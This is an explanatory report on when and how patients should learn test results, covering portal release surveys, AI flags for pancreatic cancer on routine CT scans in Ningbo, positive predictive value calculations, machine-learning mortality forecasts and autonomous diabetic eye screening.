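UT Southwestern took part in both of the large American surveys. In 2022, 95.7 percent of its portal users wanted results immediately, and in 2025, three quarters of its cancer patients wanted to hear from a clinician. Differences between hospitals or regions therefore cannot explain the gap between the two findings.

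Much depends on the test. In the 2022 survey, three quarters of the patients who had looked at results had had blood tests, and most had normal findings. *Patients and investigators determining optimal methods for releasing test results*, from OpenNotes, a group that studies patients' access to their own records, cautions that the survey covered anyone who used a portal, not just people facing serious illness. The group also suspects that preferences vary with the time since diagnosis. Bell and colleagues cite a survey of more than 8,000 patients at another medical centre that asked the same people about several tests. Release through the portal was acceptable to 57 percent for a strep throat test and to 17 percent for cancer testing.

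The 2022 survey does not show whether patients with probable cancer wanted their results released immediately. Among patients with abnormal results, 95.3 percent wanted immediate release, about the same share as among other patients. But that group included people who did not know whether their result was normal, and a slightly raised cholesterol level counted as abnormal just as a tumour did.

Hindsight also affects what patients say they want. A woman waiting for a biopsy result hopes it is clear and wants that relief as soon as possible, whereas Bhalla's respondents already knew that their results had shown cancer. Both can be right about what they want, but the hospital has to choose a release method before anyone knows the result. Experience seems to shape the preference too. Of the patients who had learned of their cancer through the portal, 54 percent would choose the portal again,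 while 20 percent of those who had heard from a clinician would choose the portal. Perhaps reading the news privately is less bad than people imagine, or perhaps patients who already preferred the portal were more likely to see their results there first.

The questions also differed. Steitz and colleagues asked whether patients wanted access as soon as possible, even before a review, while Bhalla and colleagues asked who or what should deliver the news. A patient can, without contradiction, want the doctor to ring first and want to see the report if the doctor does not ring. A scoping review of 125 publications by AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on healthcare quality, repeatedly found that most patients want both early access and a conversation. Their views on the order depend on how sensitive the result is and how long they would have to wait for the clinician. When one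 hospital let more than 4,000 patients choose between a one-day and a seven-day delay for laboratory results, 77 percent chose one day.

The survey respondents may also be unrepresentative. Steitz and colleagues invited only people who had already viewed results on a portal, and three of their four centres recruited from lists of patients who had agreed to take part in research. More than a third of their respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate. Steitz and colleagues acknowledge that people keen on immediate release may have been more likely to answer. The British survey is weaker still, because only 2 percent of the people invited responded. These figures are a poor basis for saying that nearly all patients want every result released immediately.

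### Worry

In the survey by Steitz and colleagues, 7.5 percent of people who read a result before hearing from a clinician were more worried afterwards, and 46 percent were less worried. Among patients with abnormal results, 16.5 percent became more worried, compared with 5 percent of those with normal results. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, the odds of greater worry were an estimated 2.7 times as high for patients with abnormal results.

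Many of these patients would have been worried by bad news over the telephone too, so the useful comparison is between patients who read a serious result and patients who heard the same result from a person. Bell and colleagues can make that comparison for only 26 people, all with a positive genetic test. Six of the 12 who read the result first felt a good or great deal of anxiety, compared with three of the 14 who heard it from a clinician. Critics of immediate release would expect a difference in this direction, but with so few patients it could easily be due to chance.

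Waiting is also hard on patients, and all 22 British interviewees brought this up. Some had waited well beyond the promised three weeks and feared that the hospital had lost their results. Several suggested a compromise in which the hospital would release normal results at once and hold back abnormal ones. Others pointed out that a patient who knows the policy and sees no result will conclude that it is bad, without having any facts about it.

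Some patients do not want to learn a serious result from a screen. A cancer patient on a Canadian hospital ward, interviewed for *What are you afraid of?*, wanted results to appear only after a talk with a doctor, so that they would be less frightening. Another suggested a banner next to distressing results saying that a physician would be in touch to explain. But an emergency clinician interviewed by AHRQ had met patients who were glad to have found out from the portal, because they could cry in private, gather their families and arrive at the appointment with questions. The clinician added that this was only a few patients' experience and that individual preferences mattered most.

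### Misreading in both directions

Patients can mistake a harmless result for a serious one. One woman in the Pennsylvania study saw the word "positive" and panicked, thinking she had Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer and some others. Her report was positive for a different variant, and a counsellor rang shortly afterwards to tell her she did not have Lynch syndrome. Another participant ignored the counsellor's advice not to search online and concluded that the result showed a dangerous mutation. The participant's father, who would normally have offered reassurance, had died of pancreatic cancer. The counsellor called within the hour and explained that the finding was not significant. Both participants heard from a counsellor soon after reading their results, unlike most of Bhalla's portal patients.

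Patients can also be wrongly reassured, and then they have no reason to call. In the same study, 7 of the 17 people with a variant of uncertain significance, a gene change whose effect on cancer risk is not yet known, reported that their result was negative. This mistake may do little harm at first, because doctors do not usually act on such variants, but a patient who believes the test was clear may not ask again if the laboratory later decides that the variant is dangerous. One expert whom AHRQ interviewed described patients who receive a short summary of a genetic report, think they have the answer, and cancel the appointment at which someone would have explained the rest.

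Overall, reading first did not lead to worse understanding in Pennsylvania. Of the patients who read their results in the portal, 92 percent reported them correctly, compared with 90 percent of those told by a clinician. However, 70 percent of the portal readers had spoken to a counsellor before they filled in the survey. The study therefore shows that a prompt call corrects most misunderstandings, but it provides little evidence of how patients understood the report on the evening they opened it.

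The way a portal displays a result can lead patients to overestimate or underestimate how serious it is. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of blood and other laboratory results. Colours and symbols marking values as out of range made results clearer, but they could also exaggerate trivial deviations or fail to make important ones stand out. Patients particularly struggled with borderline values and with deciding whether they needed to do anything. People do not always recognise their own confusion. In the British survey, 85 percent said reading results on the portal was not very confusing or not confusing at all, yet when asked what had been confusing, 31 percent said they had not known how to interpret the results.

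### Who can read the result, and who answers the questions

Immediate release protects patients only if they see their results, so when a clinic forgets to call, well-educated patients are the most likely to catch the mistake. In Richwine's analysis, 71 percent of college-educated patients had read results before hearing from a clinician, compared with 31 percent of those who had not finished high school. AHRQ describes a study of more than 40,000 cancer patients in which a third of Black patients had viewed any result in the portal over five years, compared with more than half of white and Asian patients. Older patients and those whose first language is not English also use portals less.

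Among people who do look, those more confident with technology are more likely to say they understand what they read. Richwine and colleagues scored respondents on how comfortable they were with apps and with finding health information online. In the top quarter, 77 percent said they understood the results they read first, compared with 53 percent in the bottom quarter. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Most patients view their test results before their doctor* (2026) adds that patients who had experienced discrimination in medical care were more likely to report the lowest understanding. Patients whose clinicians explained things clearly and involved them in decisions understood their results better, including the ones they read alone. That association does not prove that good explanations help patients understand results on the portal, but patients who know why they had a test may plausibly find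 its result easier to read.

Confused or frightened patients write to the clinic. AHRQ cites a study of more than three million test results from about 300,000 patients, in which messages from patients who had viewed a result doubled once release became immediate. At an academic dermatology practice, messages rose 11 percent per clinician. Some of the questions are trivial. One clinician told AHRQ's interviewers that patients ask why a value is one point above the normal range. Other patients only want to check that a doctor has seen the result. Lustria and colleagues conclude that frequent portal use often reflects this kind of uncertainty rather than confident self-management.

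The extra messages can affect safety. Clinicians told AHRQ that they lack a good system for handling the messages and aren't paid to answer them, and one warned that a patient's message might not reach the right doctor for hours or days. A message from someone who has just read "suspicious for malignancy" may sit in the same queue as a question about the normal range. Immediate release reduces the risk that a patient never learns of an abnormal result, but the patient still needs someone to reply.

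### What nobody has measured

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to read a serious result first or to hear it first from a clinician, so nobody knows how much of the distress comes from reading the result in the portal and how much from the cancer, or whether any difference lasts beyond the first week. The Danish trial of telephone and in-person disclosure shows such an experiment is feasible, at least when a trained person breaks the news in both groups.

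Evidence of serious harm is also thin. AHRQ found little published about specific adverse events, and the experts it interviewed knew of only a few. The most serious case they described followed a mailed letter about terminal cancer, not a portal message. The small number of reports could mean that such events are rare, but it could equally mean that hospitals seldom find out what patients do after reading a report, since no system routinely tracks this. In one survey of cancer clinicians, opposition to immediate release fell from 82 to 58 percent in a year, although many of the original respondents had dropped out by then.

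The main argument for immediate release is just as poorly tested. The VA figures and the older American studies show how often clinics fail to pass on abnormal results, and patients with their own copy would presumably catch some of those failures. But none of the studies of immediate release measured how many missed cancers patients caught this way, or whether anyone started treatment sooner. OpenNotes' *A new cancer diagnosis is never good* (2026), which summarises a commentary on Bhalla's survey, warns that delaying results could cause more missed follow-up, but also that automatic release and repeated notifications could create anxiety and force news on people who did not want it. It calls for better research and, in the meantime, letting patients control when and how they are notified. It also notes that the federal rule requires hospitals to provide results that patients ask for, not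 to push every result to every patient.

The surveys also did not record whether software had flagged the finding, so they cannot show whether patients react differently to a report that a radiologist wrote after an AI flag than to one written without AI. None of them tested the arrangement that the Pennsylvania patients liked best, in which the result arrives with a few lines from someone who has read it.

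## How certain should an AI finding be before the patient is told?

Unlike a report in a patient portal, which a specialist has at least reviewed and signed, a raw AI flag has had no human review. When a disease is rare, most flags are false alarms, even from very accurate software. Hospitals that use such software have to decide how much to check a flag before anyone phones the patient.

### Why accurate tests raise mostly false alarms

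The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease, depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease.

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

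The numerator is the number of correct flags, and the denominator is the number of correct and false flags combined. When very few people have the disease, even a tiny error rate among the many healthy people can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Pancreatic cancer is a good example because it is rare and doctors usually find it too late, so only about one patient in ten survives five years. PANDA, a program from the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, looks for pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken without contrast dye, which radiologists had long thought impossible. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports a specificity of 99.9 percent for an improved version. About 13 adults in 100,000 have the main form of the cancer. The paper estimates that if 100,000 adults had the scan, PANDA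 would correctly flag 11 people and wrongly flag about 100, a positive predictive value (PPV) of roughly 10 percent.

A specificity of 99 percent would produce 1,000 false alarms and lower the PPV to about 1 percent, even though it sounds almost as good. The developers spent two or three years closing that gap, according to *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* (陈, 2026), a profile of the team in the Chinese outlet LatePost.

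The same software has a much higher PPV among people who are more likely to be ill. When Cao and colleagues ran the original version on the scans of 16,420 patients at a Shanghai centre for pancreatic disease, 44 had the cancer, about 20 times the rate in the general population. The PPV was 56 percent. A hospital can therefore learn little from a PPV in a brochure unless its patients resemble those in the study.

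Some researchers accept much lower figures. People who have just developed diabetes have an unusually high risk of pancreatic cancer, about 0.44 percent. *Developing Performance-Guaranteed Biomarker Combination Rules with Integrated External Information under Practical Constraint* (2026) aims to identify which of them should have further screening, using PPVs of 1 to 2 percent, which means screening 50 to 100 people for every cancer found. Cao and colleagues cite a PPV of 4.4 percent for mammography, which American guidelines recommend. So medicine already tells many people about positive results that are probably false alarms. But women who go for a mammogram have chosen to be screened, unlike people who have a CT for a cough.

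### The numbers from Ningbo

Doctors at the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, in eastern China, began running the AI program PANDA on routine chest and abdominal CTs in November 2024. The patients had come for other reasons, such as bloating or a diabetes check. Zhu Kelei, who heads the pancreatic department, and his team review each scan that the program marks as high-risk and call the patient in if they think it necessary. Wang's New York Times article, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, gives the results after more than 180,000 scans.

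| Stage | Scans | Share that led to a confirmed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| PANDA reads the scan | 180,000 | about 1 in 7,500 |
| PANDA flags it | 1,400 | about 1 in 58 (1.7%) |
| Doctors decide that it needs follow-up | 300 | about 1 in 12 (8%) |

These figures are rough. "About two dozen" cancers could mean 22 or 26, and some of the 300 patients may not have had their follow-up tests, in which case the last percentage is too low. The first row counts only cancers that the program helped to find.

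Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI tool used to detect pancreatic cancer in routine CT scans*, calculates 6.1 false positives per 1,000 scans in Ningbo, compared with 1 per 1,000 in the published study. This comparison is too harsh, because the lower figure is for the improved version of the tool, after Cao and colleagues excluded flags for other disease in or near the pancreas. Without that exclusion, the original version wrongly flagged almost 10 patients per 1,000 in Shanghai. About half of those flags pointed to such disease, so a flagged patient without cancer could still have something wrong.

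By early August 2026, the Ningbo hospital had analysed more than 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, according to a Hangzhou newspaper report, *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026). That is 60 more cancers in about 60,000 more scans, a far higher yield than in the earlier figures. Perhaps patients with older flags had since come back for tests, or the hospital had changed what it counted. The report doesn't give the matching number of flags, so the PPV can't be updated.

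### At which stage should the patient hear?

Suppose *p* is the chance that a person has the cancer, *B* is the benefit of telling someone who has it, and *H* is the harm of telling someone who does not. On average, telling does more good than harm if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*.

If the Ningbo hospital told people as soon as PANDA flagged their scans, *B* would have to be about 57 times as large as *H* to justify it. If the hospital waited for the doctors' review, *B* would have to be between 11 and 12 times as large. Removing a pancreatic cancer in time could well be worth two weeks of fear for a dozen people. A ratio of 57 is much harder to defend when a doctor can remove most of the false alarms by looking at a scan the hospital already has. Watches and other devices that alert people directly have the same problem, because they are designed to alert the patient before a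 doctor reviews the finding.

The hospital can't wait for a diagnosis before telling the patient, because the patient has to come in for the next test, usually a CT with contrast dye, an MRI or an endoscopic ultrasound (a probe that a doctor passes down the throat). Inventing a harmless reason for the appointment would be a lie, and a patient who believed it might put off going. So the patient should hear after a clinician has reviewed the AI's flag and before anyone knows the diagnosis. The wording should match the chance that the patient has cancer. An honest caller would say that the scan shows something the doctors want to look at again, that most people they call back turn out not to have cancer, and when the appointment is.

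No single PPV threshold suits every disease. Because a few hours matter in a treatable emergency, such as a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, a flag for one might justify a call at a much lower PPV than a flag for a slow disease with no treatment.

### A call from a stranger

Qiu Sijun, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer, had gone to the Ningbo hospital for a routine diabetes check. Three days later Zhu, whom he had never met, phoned and asked him to come back. "I knew it couldn't be anything good," Qiu told Wang. He had a tumour, and Zhu removed it.

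Xinhua's *AI in China spots cancers doctors might have missed* (2026) describes a patient from Jiaxing named Fang, who had a chest CT because of a cough and went home with a normal result. Days later the hospital phoned about a shadow on his pancreas, and he almost dismissed the call as a scam. 财经网's *阿里肠癌AI上海新华医院试点，及时“扫到”41名无症状患者* (2026), a company press release, describes a 48-year-old engineer who had a CT after a car knocked him off his electric bike. It showed no fractures, but a doctor later phoned to ask him to have his bowel checked, because another Alibaba program had marked a piece of colon at the edge of the image. He had stage 2 colon cancer.

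These calls lack most of what SPIKES recommends. The doctor doesn't know what the patient understands, and the patient has no reason to expect bad news about an organ that nobody was examining. Nobody has asked whether the patient wants to know, either. Baile and colleagues suggest a conversation before the test, which would also help with these calls if the doctor mentioned that software will look for other diseases too. A patient who knew this would be less likely to mistake the call for a scam. Qiu said later that he did not understand how the AI worked.

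Zhu told Wang that some patients in Ningbo may refuse to come back because they think the hospital just wants their money, and widespread corruption in Chinese medicine gives them some reason to think so. He also said that the hospital lacks the staff to contact everyone who needs follow-up. If a hospital runs the software but can't make the calls, it will hold warnings about patients who believe their scans were clear. Buying more scanning capacity before hiring people to phone patients would only increase the number who need follow-up and haven't been contacted.

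### Harm on both sides

Ajit Goenka, a Mayo Clinic radiologist who also studies early detection, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" for nothing. That number is plausible, but at most about 276 people got a call and did not have cancer, since the 1,100 or so whose flags the doctors dismissed need never have heard about them. Wang does not report how the people who were called fared, how many had an invasive test, or how long they waited to be cleared. The patients journalists interviewed all had tumours.

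Qiu's and Fang's stories also show why overdiagnosis, finding a real abnormality that would never have caused the patient trouble, is a concern. Both had neuroendocrine tumours, which are rarer and less aggressive than the usual pancreatic cancer, though 20 of the Ningbo cancers were of the common, deadly kind. In Shanghai, PANDA detected 26 lesions that the original doctors had not, and 13 were cysts or similar benign growths. A patient with a harmless cyst may face years of repeat scans.

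False alarms will add up as developers check each scan for more conditions. Alibaba's newest model covers 146 abdominal conditions. It works on CTs with contrast dye, and the company does not yet consider it suitable for screening healthy people. If a program checked healthy people for 146 conditions and wrongly flagged each condition in 1 of every 1,000 people, about 14 percent of them would get at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent.

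The risk of waiting is late treatment, which for pancreatic cancer usually means death. Cao and colleagues cite a median survival of 9.8 years for high-risk people whose cancer was found by screening, compared with 1.5 years for other patients. 夏 reports that 90 percent of patients in the screened group of a Shanghai trial were alive after a year, against 49 percent of the control group. These gaps exaggerate the benefit of screening. Survival is measured from the date of diagnosis, so finding a cancer a year earlier adds a year to the figure even if the patient dies on the same day as they would have otherwise. Screening is also more likely to catch slow-growing tumours. But surgeons can remove an early pancreatic cancer and usually cannot remove a late one, so some of the benefit is surely real. Fourteen of the first two dozen Ningbo cancers were early, and a person who got the call had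 roughly a 5 percent chance of having an early cancer.

### When the radiologist disagrees with the AI

Radiologists are usually right when they reject an AI flag and the patient never hears of it. In Shanghai, after Cao and colleagues set aside flags for other disease, radiologists could easily rule out 70 of the remaining 76 false alarms.

The argument for deferring to the radiologist depends on the radiologist being able to see what triggered the flag, which is doubtful for pancreatic tumours on CTs without contrast. Cao and colleagues had 33 readers judge 291 such scans, and PANDA's sensitivity for the main type of pancreatic cancer was 34 percentage points above their average. Some trainees caught only 17 to 35 percent of the cancers. Soundappan (2026), in *Routine CT scans show steeper fat loss years before pancreatic cancer diagnosis*, describes another model that was two to three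 times as sensitive as expert radiologists on scans taken before diagnosis. Bloomberg Law's *AI Spots Pancreatic Cancer Years Before It Shows Up, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Mayo Clinic model detected signs an average of 475 days before diagnosis. At that point there is often no tumour for a human to see, so a radiologist's failure to find one is weak evidence against the flag.

Many apparent disagreements between AI and doctors are oversights by the doctors. Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) reports that in a two-month trial, Alibaba's liver program read scans from more than 10,000 patients and helped doctors find 15 small metastases they had missed. Once the spots were pointed out, there was little left to dispute. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, told Wang that some of the tumours PANDA caught should have been "super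 obvious" to a well-trained radiologist.

The hard cases are those in which a competent doctor looks at the right place and still sees nothing. Suppose the Ningbo doctors wrongly dismissed one in five of the cancers that PANDA flagged. PANDA would then have flagged 30 cancers, including the 24 that were confirmed and 6 among the 1,100 dismissed scans. Each patient whose scan was dismissed would have a cancer risk of about 1 in 180, some 40 times the rate among adults in general. The one-in-five figure is invented, because nobody has reported following up these patients. Following them up would be the most useful research the hospital could add.

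A risk of 1 in 180 probably does not justify a frightening phone call, but it does justify a second look by a specialist in that organ and a note in the record, which the patient can see on request, of why the doctors overruled the flag. If the specialist also finds nothing, but the program's score is high and a safe test would settle the question, the patient should be told about the disagreement and offered the test. 陈 describes a 75-year-old woman whose lung scan did not include the tumour. PANDA put her risk of pancreatic disease at 75 percent because a pancreatic duct looked too wide, and doctors called her back. A contrast CT showed a 1.8 cm mass, of which only 1 mm was cancer. In her case, doctors could check the duct that the program had flagged. A score with no visible reason deserves more caution, and the patient should know that the score is the only evidence.

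Cao and colleagues faced such disagreements. Of the 26 lesions that the original doctors had missed, clinicians had since found 8 through ordinary care. The researchers invited the other patients for an MRI, but only one came, which they attribute to the COVID-19 pandemic. That patient, a 57-year-old, had a 1.5 cm neuroendocrine tumour, which surgeons removed.

### Predicting death

Forecasts of death are the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. No contrast scan or biopsy can confirm such a forecast in advance, so clinicians can't follow a rule of telling the patient only after confirmation. The best trials avoided this problem by giving the forecasts only to clinicians.

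Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, studied 14,607 cancer patients at nine oncology clinics in Pennsylvania. They wanted more serious-illness conversations, in which a trained clinician asks what the patient understands about the future and what matters most to them. Every Thursday an algorithm used medical records to estimate the risk of dying within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', with a link to a list of up to six patients with the highest risks. Everyone listed had a risk of at least 10 percent and was described as someone "who may benefit" from a conversation. Clinicians also got a text reminder on the morning of the appointment unless they had opted out. The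 researchers introduced this system to groups of clinics in random order.

In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that these conversations took place at 3.6 percent of high-risk patients' visits before the nudges began and 15.2 percent afterward. Most of the gain lasted through 40 weeks. The share of dying patients who received cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent, but hospice and intensive care use did not change.

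The system sent the patients no message. The ethics board waived their consent because it judged the risk minimal. The patients heard only what their clinician chose to say, and the trial did not measure whether it distressed or helped them.

The caution about sharing the forecast was sensible. By the end of follow-up, 35 percent of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3 percent of the others. The algorithm was good at identifying the sicker group, but telling those patients to expect death within six months would have misled most of them. A conversation about someone's wishes is worth having even if the forecast is wrong, so a PPV far too low to justify announcing the forecast could still be high enough to prompt that conversation.

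Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, also contacted patients. The algorithm had rated all 4,450 as high risk, and their clinicians already received text reminders. Some patients, chosen at random, also received a three-question survey before their appointment to prepare them for the conversation. The survey alone made no difference. When it was combined with weekly comparisons of clinicians with their peers, 14.1 percent of patients had a conversation on record within six months, compared with 11.2 percent with the reminders alone. That difference only just reached statistical significance.

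Of the patients who answered the survey, 88 percent wanted "all the details" from their care team. But only half of those surveyed answered, and wanting details from a familiar doctor is different from wanting a percentage from an algorithm. Sending a survey only to high-risk patients also gives them a hint of the forecast.

Clinicians are divided on whether to tell patients the forecast itself. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 cancer doctors, nurses and social workers. A social worker said that many Chinese immigrant patients ask for a number to help them prepare for the funeral and talk to relatives. Others worried about taking away hope. One oncologist described how patients gradually come to sense that they are dying, and said, "I don't want to disturb the peace."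 Several wanted to see data on accuracy before using the tool with patients.

Clinicians may not be good at catching errors in this kind of output. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 51 oncologists estimated survival for invented patients with lung cancer. Of their estimates, 54.9 percent were accurate, and seeing a machine's estimate raised that by about 21 percentage points. The study measured accuracy against another prognostic index, so the result mostly shows that the doctors moved towards the machine's estimate. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, found that clinicians gave an algorithm's advice more weight than that of a clinician from a different profession. Clinicians would presumably move towards a bad estimate too.

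### Bentham's sum

In *Breaking Bad News in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Medicine*, Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) ask whether it is right to tell someone that they will soon die. They use the felicific calculus of the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that an act is good if it produces more pleasure than pain. They score Bentham's seven factors between −1 (pain) and +1 (pleasure).

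| Bentham's term | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong is the feeling? | −0.9 |
| Duration | How long does it last? | 0 |
| Certainty | How likely is it? | 0 or below |
| Propinquity | How soon does it come? | 0 or below |
| Fecundity and purity | Will more of the same follow, or the opposite? | −1 |
| Extent | How many people does it affect? | +1 for each person |

They conclude that disclosure may not be justifiable for the dying person's sake alone, but that the benefit to relatives justifies it. Relatives grieve longer and harder after an unexpected death, so a warning spares many people some pain, and in total this outweighs the patient's suffering.

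Post and colleagues offer their scores as an aid to thinking, but they use different comparisons for relatives and patients. They compare the relatives' position with silence, in which the death comes as a shock, while they mostly judge the patient's pain as if the alternative were no pain at all. As they say when discussing duration, a patient who hears nothing will usually get sicker, become confused and frightened, and work it out. Comparing both with silence would raise the patient's scores. Post and colleagues also leave out much of what patients gain from being told, such as the chance to refuse a last round of chemotherapy or to see a brother again.

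Second, the argument does not show that the doctor should tell the patient. If the gain lies in preparing the relatives, the doctor could tell them and not the patient, as doctors in some countries still do. The argument is also weaker for a patient with no close family. Post and colleagues concede this and reply that such people are few, but a childless widower surely has as much claim to the truth about his own death as anyone else. His claim has to rest on something other than how many people will mourn him, most plausibly that it is his life and he has decisions to make about it.

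For AI, the most serious limit is the assumption that death is nearly certain. Post and colleagues acknowledge that real predictions are less certain and that a false one brings only harm. Under the earlier inequality, if 35 percent of the people on a list will die within the period, telling all of them does more good than harm only if the benefit to each person who dies is almost twice the harm to each person who does not. That might be true where there is something to plan or a treatment to refuse. It is less likely in another of their examples, a scan that detects Alzheimer's disease four years before symptoms with about 80 percent accuracy, at a time when they could point to no treatment.

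People also differ in what they want from a forecast. Patients with head and neck cancer in the focus groups for *Head and neck cancer patients’ preferences for individualized prognostic information* thought it important to hear about their life expectancy. Most were satisfied with general terms, but some wanted numbers. Post and colleagues suggest finding out a patient's preferences before predicting when they will die. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the algorithm ran every Thursday on everyone with an appointment the following week.

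## What happens when a machine gives the patient the result directly?

The doctors in Ningbo looked at each flagged scan before anyone phoned a patient, and the Pennsylvania forecasts went only to clinicians. In a few settings, though, software issues the result without a clinician reading the case first. The best-studied example is an eye test for people with diabetes. Smartwatches also send their wearers alerts about heart rhythm and blood pressure, and some genetics programmes deliver certain results by website or chatbot.

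### Ten minutes at the camera

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and this damage is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Early treatment can often prevent the blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many never go. According to The Ophthalmologist, a magazine for eye specialists, the share of American patients who have the recommended yearly examination can be as low as 20 percent.

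The autonomous version takes place during an ordinary diabetes appointment. A staff member seats the patient at a camera and photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp vision. Software checks the images and prompts the operator to retake poor ones. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, for adults in 2018. Within a minute, it gives one of three results: disease is present and the patient should see a specialist, disease is absent and the patient should be tested again in 12 months, or the images are still too poor after three attempts.

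The software determines the result, and a member of staff reads it and tells the patient while they are still in the clinic. In SPIKES terms, the patient has someone with them and gets a next step, but that person may know little about eyes.

### The ACCESS trial

ACCESS, a randomised trial that began in November 2021, tested this arrangement at two Johns Hopkins diabetes clinics for children and young people in Baltimore. It enrolled 164 patients aged 8 to 21 who had no known eye disease and had not had an eye examination in the past six months. The researchers assigned 81 to have the AI test on the spot and referred the other 83 to an optometrist or ophthalmologist. The referred patients received more support than usual. A coordinator used a script to explain why the examination mattered and gave each family a handout on how to get one.

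All 81 patients in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22 percent of the referral group within six months. The gap is not very surprising, since the AI group only had to stay another ten minutes.

The follow-up after a bad result is more relevant. The software reported disease in 25 of the 81. The coordinator told these patients straight away and went through a second script, about follow-up care, and 16 of them (64 percent) saw an eye specialist within six months. The researchers compared this with the 22 percent in the referral group, but those patients were going for a routine check and nobody had told them anything was wrong. None of the 18 who went had the disease. ACCESS therefore shows that young people are more likely to see a specialist after hearing that their eyes are damaged than after hearing that they should have them checked. That would presumably hold if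 a human had read the photographs.

A retina specialist reviewed all the images as a safeguard, because the FDA had not authorised the test for people under 22. Compared with that review, the software missed no cases and had a specificity of 78.9 percent. Those two figures imply that about 10 of the 25 patients had the disease, and that the coordinator told the other 15 or so that they had an eye disease when, on the specialist's reading, they did not. The output was worded as a diagnosis, but at this age it was closer to a flag for further examination. The test should do better in adults, because they have the disease more often and its specificity in adults was 91 percent in the trial that led to its authorisation.

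Of the patients who had the test, 85 percent would choose it again, while 57 percent would choose an examination by an eye care professional. The trial measured attendance and satisfaction, so it doesn't show how worried the 15 were.

### Speed, the machine or the person in the room

ACCESS cannot separate the effect of a fast result from that of the software or the coordinator. Two studies in American clinics come closer to doing so. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) compared AI, human and hybrid reading of photographs in a programme that screened 2,243 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Redesigning Clinical Pathways for Immediate Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Results*, Pedersen, Cuadros and colleagues (2021) studied what an instant AI result might achieve by having optometrists read the images in place of the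 software while the patient waited. Staff then used the result to counsel the patient and, when necessary, booked the specialist appointment on the spot.

| Who read the photographs | When the result came | Referred patients who saw a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Bay Area | Within 48 hours | 35.5% (99 of 279) |
| AI and people, Bay Area | Up to 7 days | 11.7% (12 of 103) |
| People, Bay Area | Up to 7 days | 12.0% (14 of 117) |
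| Optometrists, Pedersen and colleagues | During the visit | 72% |
| The same programme before the change | Later | 35% |

The Bay Area percentages count only visits to the university's own eye institute. Patients with slower results may have gone elsewhere, as many in the AI group did. Counting visits anywhere, 69.2 percent of the AI group saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days. The researchers also did not assign patients to the three workflows at random. Still, the hybrid workflow also used AI and did no better than people alone, so the software itself is unlikely to explain the difference.

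Pedersen and colleagues doubled attendance with human readers, but they changed several things at once and compared attendance with that of past patients. A randomised trial in Rwanda better isolated the effect of timing. Some patients got an AI-assisted result immediately, and others waited three to five days for one from human graders. Attendance was about 30 percent higher, in relative terms, with the immediate result. The counselling and booking in Pedersen's clinics may explain why attendance rose much more there, although the two settings differ in many other ways.

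Speed and a booked appointment therefore explain more of the improvement in follow-up than the machine does. AI matters mainly because it can read images at every appointment in a clinic that has no optometrist. This could help the patients whom referral serves worst. The Ophthalmologist describes a Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 adults in which patients screened by AI were more likely to reach an eye specialist than similar patients referred by a clinician. The difference was clearest among African Americans. The study was retrospective and covered a single health system, so it cannot establish the cause.

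### An alert on the wrist

A watch comes closer to giving the patient the result directly, because nobody else needs to be present. The Apple Heart Study, which Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues published in 2019, looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Blood thinners lower that risk. The 419,297 participants, none of whom had a known diagnosis, installed an app that used the watch's optical sensor to check their pulse while they were still. The app notified them only if five out of six readings within 48 hours were irregular.

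Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 people (0.5 percent) got a notification. The study offered each of them a video consultation with a doctor, who could post them an ECG patch (a stick-on heart recorder) to wear for up to a week. Only 945 had the consultation, and 450 returned a patch with usable data.

The patch showed atrial fibrillation in 34 percent of those 450. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because the rhythm often comes and goes and people put the patch on about two weeks after the alert. When someone received another notification while wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84 percent of the time. That positive predictive value is far higher than any in Ningbo.

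More than half of the people notified never had the consultation that the study had arranged for them. Many still took the alert seriously, since 57 percent of those who answered a survey after 90 days had contacted a doctor outside the study. Unlike a clinic, which can call a patient again, a watch can't detect that its wearer has dismissed the alert.

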